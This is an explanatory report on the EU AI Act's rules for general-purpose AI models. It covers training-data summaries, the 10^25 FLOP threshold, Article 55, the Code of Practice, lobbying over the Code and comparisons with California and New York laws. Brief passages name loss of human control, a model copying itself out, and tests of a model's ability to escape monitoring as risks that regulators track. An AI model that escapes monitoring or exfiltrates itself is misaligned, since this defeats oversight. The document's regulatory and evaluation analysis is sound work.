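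Removing false matches and non-English texts left 1,394 cards, or 0.033% of the total, along with 41 discussions and 132 records of changes. Of the 1,012 cards that belonged to models, 955 contained a statement about compliance or responsibility. Owners usually declared briefly that their model complied or that compliance was the user's responsibility, and seldom explained how anyone had achieved it. Nine cards claimed that the Act didn't apply. One model's owner cited the threshold of 10^23 FLOP as part of the Act, but it comes from the non-binding guidelines.

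The tiny percentage is poor evidence of how many developers comply. Just over half of the cards describe datasets or demo applications, which Chapter V doesn't cover, and many of the models are probably too small or too specialised to count as general-purpose. A developer can also document a model thoroughly without mentioning the Act, or publish the documentation on its own website. The content of the statements is more informative. Most owners who mentioned the law wrote about who was responsible and gave little that a reader could check.

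The training summaries provide better evidence, because the law requires providers to publish them. Blankvoort and his colleagues found five in January 2026. Their project at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 by early August, when enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need one but don't have one. The threat of fines probably explains much of the increase.

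The researchers also graded the summaries for transparency and usefulness. Apertus 1.5 got a B+ and an A+, and the small French developer Pleias got the top grade for both. Most summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic got a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. These grades reflect the researchers' own reading of the law, and the AI Office may judge the same documents differently. Some faults are clear, though. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider named the specific websites it crawled. It also criticises wording such as "may use", which leaves unclear whether a company took a given measure.

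### How heavy these duties are

The law mostly requires paperwork from the provider of an ordinary model. The provider needs no permission to release the model and doesn't have to reach any level of accuracy or safety. If a model gives bad medical advice, its provider can still comply with Article 53 as long as the documents describe the model properly. By contrast, once the high-risk rules apply, the maker of a CV screener will have to put it through a conformity assessment before selling it.

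The copyright policy is the exception because it affects how a developer builds the model. To obey opt-outs, a developer has to exclude material before training, because it is hard to remove afterwards. For this reason, the European Commission doesn't require developers to retrain models released before August 2025 where retraining is impossible or disproportionately burdensome.

A company that ignores the paperwork can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so for a small company the relevant maximum is €15 million. The rules may also influence which models stay available. The owners of two older versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion gave the Act's coming requirements as one reason for retiring them, in a Hugging Face discussion quoted by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues. They were also reducing their range of models, so it isn't clear how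 much the Act contributed.

### Complaints from rights holders and developers

Writers, publishers and musicians complain that they can't tell from a summary whether a developer used their work. The European Parliament agrees, and in March 2026 it adopted a resolution on copyright and AI by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (European Parliament, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*). According to SCL's *MEPs issue report on copyright and AI*, MEPs want an itemised list of every copyrighted work used in training.

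In its explanatory notice, the European Commission had already argued that such a list would go beyond the Act, which requires only a "summary" that is comprehensive without being technically detailed. This is a convincing reading of the current law, but the summary doesn't help a photographer with a small website, which will rarely be among the top 10% of domains by amount of content. The Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular site, but this is voluntary. In its July 2026 reply to Parliament, it promised to explore further ways for rights holders to get the information they need.

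Poor compliance makes it harder to tell how much of the problem comes from the template, because if no large developer has published a proper list of domains, nobody knows how useful one would be. The poor compliance is partly due to unclear instructions. Soon after publication, Bertuzzi (2025) pointed out in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that they did not specify whether the 10% applied to each type of content separately or to all content together. The AI Office has begun to press developers, asking more than 30 companies in August 2026 how they comply with the copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

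Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that disclosing what a dataset contains won't make companies accountable while the practices and reasoning behind it stay hidden. Two developers could filter the same web archive very differently and still publish similar summaries.

Developers object on grounds of cost and secrecy. The law firm Shoosmiths' *AI transparency* warns that providers may need new systems for tracking their data and answering rights holders' questions. Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* argues that if small developers can produce a summary, well-funded ones can too. This answers the objection about cost well, but it is weaker on secrecy. The developers with the best summaries had mostly chosen to publish their data anyway, while a company that competes through its choice of data,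 or fears a lawsuit over it, has more to lose by disclosing it.

The European Commission tried to address the worry about secrecy by requiring different levels of detail for different sources. Providers must name large public datasets but can reveal little about material they have licensed. They can describe other private datasets in general terms unless these are already publicly known. As a result, the Swiss institute has to disclose more about its sources than a company that buys most of its data.

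## What the law asks of a frontier model

The Swiss institute trained its model with about 70% of the computation at which the AI Act presumes a model carries systemic risk. If it had crossed that threshold, it would have had to notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it found, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These safety duties, set out in Article 55, apply in addition to the documents that every provider prepares.

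Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale through the products that contain them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition doesn't mention computing power. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives loss of control over the model as one example of a systemic risk.

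### Two ways into the upper tier

The upper tier is for models with "high-impact capabilities", the Act's term for capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Article 51* presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The panel's members took up their posts in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Annex XIII lists the factors the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, the amount of computing used, the results of capability tests and the number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market.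 Negotiators removed that figure from the classification rule in December 2023, but it remains in Annex XIII as a reason for designation.

A designated provider must meet the safety duties from the day the Commission informs it. After six months it can ask for a reassessment, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

### Estimating the training compute

The formula from the Apertus example, six times the parameters times the training tokens, shows how the presumption works for two invented models. One has 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data:

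6 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

It is 20% above the line. The other has 30 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (30 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This model has used just over a quarter of what the presumption requires.

The parameters here are active parameters, the ones used to process each token. In a "dense" model all parameters are active, and the European Commission gives the formula only for dense models. Many large models now use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. If the 100 billion active parameters belonged to a model with 600 billion in total, using the total in the formula would give 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, six times too much. The Commission's more general method is to count the operations actually performed in training, which also means using the active parameters.

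A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. In one example, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip peaks at 989 trillion operations a second and achieves half of that. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days.

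The total includes both the main training run and the computing later used to improve the model, through fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. It also includes the computing used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data is public. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computing used for all 100. The 30-billion-parameter model could therefore start well below the threshold and cross it later, if its developer used another 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP to improve it.

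Other computing doesn't count, including safety tests, failed experiments and the training of separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning. The most important exclusion applies to distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's output. The developer must count the computing used to generate that output, unless the output is public, but not the computing used to train the large model. A developer could therefore train a large model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and distil a smaller one from it with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller model would fall below the threshold, even if it had inherited much of the larger one's ability, and would enter the upper tier only by designation.

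Estimates may be off by up to 30%. The true figure for the 100-billion-parameter model could therefore be as low as 8.4 × 10^24, below the threshold. Its provider would still have to notify the Commission, because the duty depends on the estimate.

### Notice and rebuttal

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that its model will meet it. Developers reserve computing well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate how much they will use before the main training run begins. The notice can therefore be due months before the model is ready to test. It must give the estimated computing to two significant figures and explain the method. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking the computing it uses for as long as it develops the model. If a provider fails to give a required notice, the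 Commission can both designate the model and fine the provider.

The provider can argue in its notice that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the Commission looks for arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, such as actual or forecast test results. Safeguards don't count, because in the Commission's view a model that is dangerous without them still poses systemic risks, and they are part of how the provider meets its duties. Those duties continue while the Commission considers the case and end if it informs the provider that it accepts the arguments. The provider must give notice again if the facts change substantially.

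The Commission judges "the most advanced models" relative to the current leaders. If a developer used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP today to train a model no better than the original GPT-4, it would have a good case for leaving the upper tier, since the leading models are now far ahead. In principle, such rebuttals could keep the threshold up to date one model at a time. But under the Act they are meant for exceptional cases, and providers don't know what test result would be low enough, because the Commission names no benchmark or score.

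### Article 55 and the Safety and Security chapter

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* sets four duties. The provider must evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level. It must keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Until a European technical standard exists, a provider can show compliance by following the Code of Practice. Providers that don't follow it must convince the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

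The Code's Safety and Security chapter turns the four duties into ten commitments. A signatory first writes a framework, a standing document describing how it will assess and manage systemic risks across all its models. It then sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of completing the framework.

For each model, the provider then identifies the risks. Four are compulsory:

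- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The provider must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each could lead to harm. The scientific panel has divided its first work in a similar way.

The provider next analyses the risks, using outside evidence, such as research and incident data, and tests of the model itself. The tests must bring out the model's full ability, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen may explain it once someone removes its safety training. The provider then uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe each kind of harm is.

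The provider then compares its risk estimates with acceptance criteria it set in advance. These are normally capability tiers, such as the point at which a model would give real help to a novice trying to build a weapon, with a safety margin for error. If the risk isn't acceptable, the provider must add safeguards, restrict the release, or hold back or withdraw the model. Typical safeguards include filtering the training data, monitoring user requests and giving access to vetted customers first.

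The provider thus has to state a limit and respect it, but it chooses the limit. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that providers use their own criteria to decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these decisions as choices. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The objection seems right about the acceptance criteria. Two signatories could find the same ability in their models, and one could release its model while the other held back, without either breaching the Code.

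The provider names the kinds of attacker it intends to withstand and takes security measures to match, mainly to stop anyone stealing the model's parameters. The Code waives this commitment if a more capable model is already available for anyone to download, since theft would then add little danger.

All of this goes into a model report, which the provider should send to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. A provider acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The provider doesn't have to wait for approval, so customers may start using the model before the AI Office has reviewed the report.

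The Code also covers who inside the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides the work into four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who own it, and giving assurance that the arrangement works. The company must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

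### Outside evaluators and incident deadlines

Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators. Parliament gave up compulsory independent experts in the December 2023 compromise, but the Code reinstated them for signatories. A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test its model unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or unless an early search for evaluators has failed.

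The second exception matters because there are few such evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop on who should qualify, to which the AI Office invited 20 experienced organisations. The AI Office proposed scoring evaluators on their expertise and on their freedom from the provider's financial, managerial and operational influence, though the scoring system is still provisional. It has also said it will consider the field's immaturity when enforcing the rules, which is reasonable but leaves a good deal of room for weak testing in the first years.

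Under the Code, the period for filing a first incident report starts when the provider learns that its model was involved.

| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
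| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

While the incident continues, the provider updates the AI Office at least every four weeks. It submits a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. These deadlines bind only signatories, but the Act requires other providers to report "without undue delay".

### What Anthropic published in 2026

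Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models and a signatory of the Code, publishes much about safety that the law does not require. In the autumn of 2026, for example, it gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data so that METR could assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that can lead to systemic risk.

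METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say which of them rested on redacted material, but readers can't check them.

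Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams.

| What Anthropic did or plans | Article 55 | Code of Practice |
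|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment of its research speed | No such duty | Outside testing of models, with exceptions |
| Evaluators working permanently inside the company | No such duty | No such duty |
| Publishing the assessment with redactions | No duty to publish | Published summaries where needed to manage risk; the AI Office gets the full report |
| Publishing measures of AI's share in its research | No duty to publish | No such duty |

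Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, says that Anthropic's chief executive asked for outside evaluators and an exemption from antitrust law without mentioning that Europe had already written much of this into law. The criticism is fair for outside testing, at least where a company has signed the Code. But neither the Act nor the Code offers an antitrust exemption or requires evaluators to work inside a company. The AI Office may be moving towards requiring evaluators to do so, since the European Commission, in its *Call for participants*, asks experts for advice on "embedded evaluations".

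### Why 10^25, and how many models exceed it

The Council's draft of November 2023 set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The negotiators probably lowered it to 10^25 because the higher threshold would have covered no model at the time, while the lower one covered GPT-4 and very few others. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra about 5 × 10^25. No model in its data passed 10^26 until xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025.

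Epoch AI's latest count lists 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers. The developers include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and Chinese firms such as ByteDance and Huawei. Another 22 models may exceed that threshold. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the current number is certainly higher.

The list also doesn't show which models are subject to the safety duties today. Some of the 33 may never have gone on the EU market, and those that went on it before August 2025 are still in their transition period. Many of the estimates are rough, because developers seldom publish how much computing they used and Epoch AI often has to infer it from test scores.

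Forecasts show the number of models above a given compute threshold growing quickly. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects around 30 notable models above the higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. It concludes that regulators who use a compute threshold must either raise it over time or cope with many models.

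### The calls to update the line

The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which is secondary law that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary", and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons.

France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold for "systemic" AI models to ease the burden on European developers, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Mistral had an interest in this change, since Epoch AI estimates that its Mistral Large 2 model is at about twice the threshold. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped lead the drafting of the Code, also supported revising the threshold. The Commission promised to brief governments on its plans in September 2025.

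In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, while the criteria for systemic risk had moved down the list, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens more models would soon cross the threshold and that the Commission still hadn't committed to changing it.

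### How well compute tracks capability

Among models of the same generation, training compute is a fairly good guide to capability. To test its method, Epoch AI hid the known training compute of each model and estimated it from the model's test scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to separate a model trained with 10^24 floating-point operations from one trained with 10^26, but not to tell whether a model near the Act's 10^25 threshold is above or below it.

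Across generations the relationship is weaker, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gave unusually direct evidence of this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosing in December 2026 that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure covers later training as well as the main run, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong. Anthropic says outsiders have generally overestimated its computing, which is a reason to be careful with the counts and forecasts above.

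Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOPs weakens the case for a 10^26 threshold more than the case for the EU's 10^25. Those models could still have used nine times the EU threshold, and Anthropic hasn't given figures for individual models. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish has argued that 10^26, the threshold in California's law on frontier developers, misses capable models. Anthropic has recommended lowering California's threshold to 10^25 since June, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he thinks it trains more efficiently, so the recommendation isn't plainly self-serving.

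Kaplan's post also compares models by how well they predict text after the main training run. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) did almost equally well by that measure, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning can account for such gains. The EU's measure includes the computing used for reinforcement learning, so these gains are less likely to escape it than they would a limit on the main run alone. It is hard to say how much less likely, because Anthropic hasn't published how much computing each version's later training used.

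The Act's measure leaves out the computing a model uses when it answers. "Reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o3 work through a problem at length before they reply, which can make them perform much better without more training. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The faster growth began at roughly the same time as reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived.

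### Keeping, raising or replacing the line

Whether the 10^25 FLOP threshold is now too low or too high depends on what the upper tier is for. If it is for the most advanced models of the day, as the Act's definition suggests, the threshold should rise with the compute used in the largest training runs, which Epoch AI estimated was growing 4.6-fold a year. Three years of growth at that rate from December 2023 would raise the threshold to about 10^27 FLOP, and most of this year's Claude models would have used a tenth of that or less.

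If the tier is meant for models that can do a certain amount of harm, its compute threshold should fall. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 would now take about 5 × 10^22, which is less than the Commission's rule of thumb for calling a model general-purpose. Neither this calculation nor the earlier one is a serious proposal for a threshold, since both assume that a trend held steady for three years. But they start from the same number and end up about 20,000 times apart, so updating the threshold is more than a technical adjustment.

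The best reason to raise the threshold is that it covers models that are no longer remarkable. A small developer whose model resembles the leaders of 2023 has to run a full safety programme or successfully rebut the model's classification, and the AI Office has to read its reports when it could be studying stronger models. A threshold set relative to the largest training run would keep the number of covered models manageable. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, only about 11 notable models in 2030 would use more than a tenth of the computing of the largest run. However, a developer couldn't know in advance where the threshold would be when its model was ready, and an efficient company could stay below it with a model as capable as any.

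Keeping the compute threshold has practical advantages. A developer can calculate training compute before the model exists, and an inspector can check the figure against records of chips and electricity. By contrast, a model's dangerous abilities may become clear only after months of testing. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper, defends thresholds on the condition that regulators update them and combine them with other measures. That position fits the Act's design reasonably well, since the Act allows for both rebuttal and designation.

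Testing a model's capabilities instead of measuring its training compute would fit the law's purpose better. Kaplan proposes combining tests of the finished model, of its ability to escape monitoring and of AI's role in building its successors, and having independent evaluators check the results. But developers can run the same test in ways that give different scores, and a test needs a model that already exists, so it can't replace a notice that the provider sends before training begins.

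The evidence therefore favours keeping the notification threshold low and relying more on capabilities to decide who owes the full safety duties. The Commission could do this without a new law by publishing the test results that would normally take a model out of the upper tier and those that would bring a smaller one in. Such results are close to the criteria it moved down its list in February 2026.

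## The Code of Practice and the dispute over how strict the rules are

The Act's articles on models leave most of the practical detail to the Code of Practice, including which risks providers must assess and how quickly they must report an incident. Companies, campaigners and governments who disagreed about how strict the model rules should be therefore fought mainly over the Code. They argued about its wording until July 2025, and then about whether companies should sign it.

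### What a signature is worth

Article 56 makes the Code voluntary but gives it some official weight. The AI Office and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, assess whether a code is adequate, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms that they found this one adequate. The Commission can also approve a code by implementing act, which gives it "general validity" across the EU. If nobody had finished a code by August 2025, the Commission could have imposed common rules on every provider, according to its guidelines (European Commission, 2025).

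A signatory has less legal protection than a company that follows a harmonised European standard, which creates a presumption that the company complies with the law. Following the Code is only a recognised way to show compliance, and only until such standards exist.

The practical gains from signing are larger. The Commission mainly checks whether a signatory follows the Code, and it may reduce a company's fine in light of commitments the company has carried out. For the first year, it also promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. A company can opt out of a chapter, but it then loses these advantages for the duties in that chapter. According to the European Commission, a company can also withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and signatories can choose whether to sign the new version.

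A company that doesn't sign must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the law. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis", which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. The company can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

The European Commission says in its answers to questions about the final text that the Code "does not impose obligations". That is legally correct, but companies that reject the Code are measured against it too, through the gap analysis. For example, Article 55 doesn't mention outside testing, so a company that hasn't signed could use only its own testers. It would still have to persuade the AI Office that this was as good as the independent evaluation the Code normally requires.

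### How the text changed between drafts

The AI Office began the drafting process in July 2024 and appointed 13 independent experts to lead it. More than 1,400 people took part and sent in over 1,600 written submissions. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* dates the three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

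The biggest known concessions to developers came between the second and third drafts. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, traces several of them to lobbying papers. Both groups campaign against corporate influence, and they published the investigation before the final text appeared. The table also covers what happened afterwards.

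| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that providers had to assess | A risk for "potential consideration" | Not one of the four compulsory risks, but providers must consider risks to fundamental rights |
| Datasets obtained from others | Copyright checks | Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information | No separate measure |
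| Output that infringes copyright | A prohibition on infringing uses | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk | Technical safeguards, and a ban on infringing use in the provider's terms |
| Outside evaluation of the most capable models | The default | No longer the default | Required, with exceptions |

Google and Microsoft both asked the drafters, in identical words, to make discrimination an optional risk. The two companies also objected to the copyright checks, which they said would "reverse the burden of proof". Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. The papers show what the companies wanted, and the next draft gave them much of it. This doesn't prove that the drafters changed the text because the companies asked, but the match on discrimination is hard to put down to chance.

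Access to the drafters was unequal. The AI Office held special workshops for model developers, and 15 of the companies reportedly invited, nearly half, were American. About 350 other organisations could not attend. In the general meetings, participants had to submit questions beforehand through an online tool and could not unmute themselves. Google complained to the Commission that other groups heavily outnumbered developers. That was true, but developers had more influence because they could speak directly with the drafters. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act didn't require the AI Office to include civil society.

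The American government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code in April 2025, Euronews (2025) reported. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the mission called the Code excessively burdensome and wanted the Commission to pause the AI Act.

The last round of changes gave developers only part of what they wanted. The human rights organisation WITNESS had criticised the third draft for retreating from outside evaluation. The final text partly restored it, and WITNESS called that version "more balanced" than the earlier drafts. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the technology industry association CCIA thought the safety measures had improved but the rules on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse.

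Five members of the European Parliament accused the Commission of allowing the last-minute removal of public transparency measures and the weakening of the rules on risk assessment. They also complained that most developers had reportedly received the full final draft, while Parliament had not been able to comment on it. One of the five, Brando Benifei, had led Parliament's negotiations on the Act. He also said that Parliament's negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that developers had won enough concessions to have "no excuse not to uphold the Code".

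### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported that the Commission's first list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, had about 26 companies. Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft were among them. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including those four, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. It also included much smaller firms, such as Pleias, whose training summaries earned top grades. ByteDance and Huawei, two Chinese companies with models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold in Epoch AI's data, were not on the list.

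Mistral was early to back the code. Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* relays a Politico report that Mistral would sign because it found the rules "manageable", and argues that this made it harder for bigger companies to object. Google had earlier cast doubt on its own participation.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said in a statement quoted by PPC Land that the Code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", but he didn't say which measures he meant. Meta had warned during the drafting that it would not sign without significant changes, and the concessions in the third draft evidently weren't enough. Meta was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026.

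Meta refused to sign the Code, but it has the same legal duties as its competitors, from the same dates. According to Mätzler, when the AI Office sent its first formal questions to providers in August 2026, it expected them to have signed the Code or to have complied with its three chapters in some other way.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. In a statement on X in July 2025, xAI said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright provisions an overreach.

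This choice is surprising if the main problem with the Code is the work involved, because the safety chapter is by far the most demanding of the three. It makes more sense if the main problem was training data. An employee of a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted outside evaluation and risk reduction, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, had also called copyright the "make or break" chapter in a paper.

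### The corporate letter and the Digital Omnibus

On 3 July 2025, a week before the Code came out, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas and Mistral, published an open letter to the Commission under the slogan "Stop the Clock". They asked for a two-year pause on the rules for high-risk systems, then due in August 2026, and on those for general-purpose models, due within weeks. They argued that unclear and overlapping EU rules were holding back European companies, and that a pause would leave time to simplify them.

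Joel Kaplan cited the letter in support of Meta's refusal, but most of its signatories were in a very different position from Meta. An aircraft manufacturer or a bank mainly builds on other firms' models or buys finished products, so the high-risk rules would usually burden it far more than Chapter V would. Mistral, which develops its own large models, was an exception. It signed the letter and, within days, said it would sign the Code. The two decisions are compatible, because a company can want a law postponed and still choose the easiest way to comply with it.

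The Commission at first rejected any delay. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said there would be "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause", according to Uuk in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*. The promise of no grace period was already doubtful for models, because the Commission couldn't fine anyone for a year and had promised signatories lenient treatment. Four months later the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which became law in July 2026. It gave companies 16 extra months for the sensitive uses in Annex III and 12 for regulated products, but no extra time for models.

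The official reason for the delay was that technical standards were missing, and Cooley adds that companies and governments had raised serious concerns about the pace. This partly explains why legislators left the model rules alone, since developers already had the Code as a substitute for standards. Their duties had also applied since August 2025, so a pause would have meant suspending rules that many companies were already following. A Tech Policy Press article co-written by a representative of the Future of Life Institute had made a similar argument in the summer of 2025. It answered the claim that the model rules weren't ready by pointing out that the drafters had presented an overview of the final Code on 3 July, the day the companies published their letter.

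The missing standards only partly explain the new dates for the high-risk duties. The Commission had proposed tying the dates to the arrival of standards, but Parliament and the Council replaced this with fixed dates. As the law firm Paul Weiss points out, the duties will now start whether or not the standards are ready. Legislators seem to have valued certainty about the date at least as much as having the standards in place.

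Critics blame lobbying for the Commission's proposals to loosen the Act. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compares the proposals with the positions of large technology companies and their associations. The comparison may help explain why the Commission made them, but it doesn't fit the outcome for models well, because Chapter V binds the largest American developers more directly than any other part of the Act and was left unchanged. Critics could reply that those companies had already obtained what they most wanted when the drafters rewrote the Code.

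The Omnibus rolled back none of the model duties already in force, but it softened the duty to support staff's understanding of AI. The website *Digital Omnibus on AI* is therefore not quite right to say that the law rolled back nothing already in force. The Omnibus also tightened the rules for some developers by banning systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban covers general-purpose image and video generators, as well as purpose-built apps, if their providers fail to take reasonable safety measures.

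### How the rules compare with American state laws

California and New York have written their own laws for frontier developers. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The table covers SB 53 as signed and the RAISE Act as amended. The last column gives the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

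| | AI Act, models with systemic risk | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Providers of models presumed to qualify above 10^25 FLOP, or designated by the Commission; no minimum revenue | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP with revenue over $500 million | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP with revenue over $500 million | Providers and deployers of listed uses and products, at any size |
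| Main duties | Test the model, reduce risks, secure the model, report incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents | Risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight |
| Approval by an authority before release | No | No | No | No general approval, but a conformity assessment |
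| Outside checks | Independent evaluation under the Code, with exceptions | Not required, but developers must disclose their use of outside evaluators | Not required | An independent body for many regulated products; mostly self-assessment for Annex III |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
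| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the lower figure for small firms |
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | December 2027 and August 2028 |

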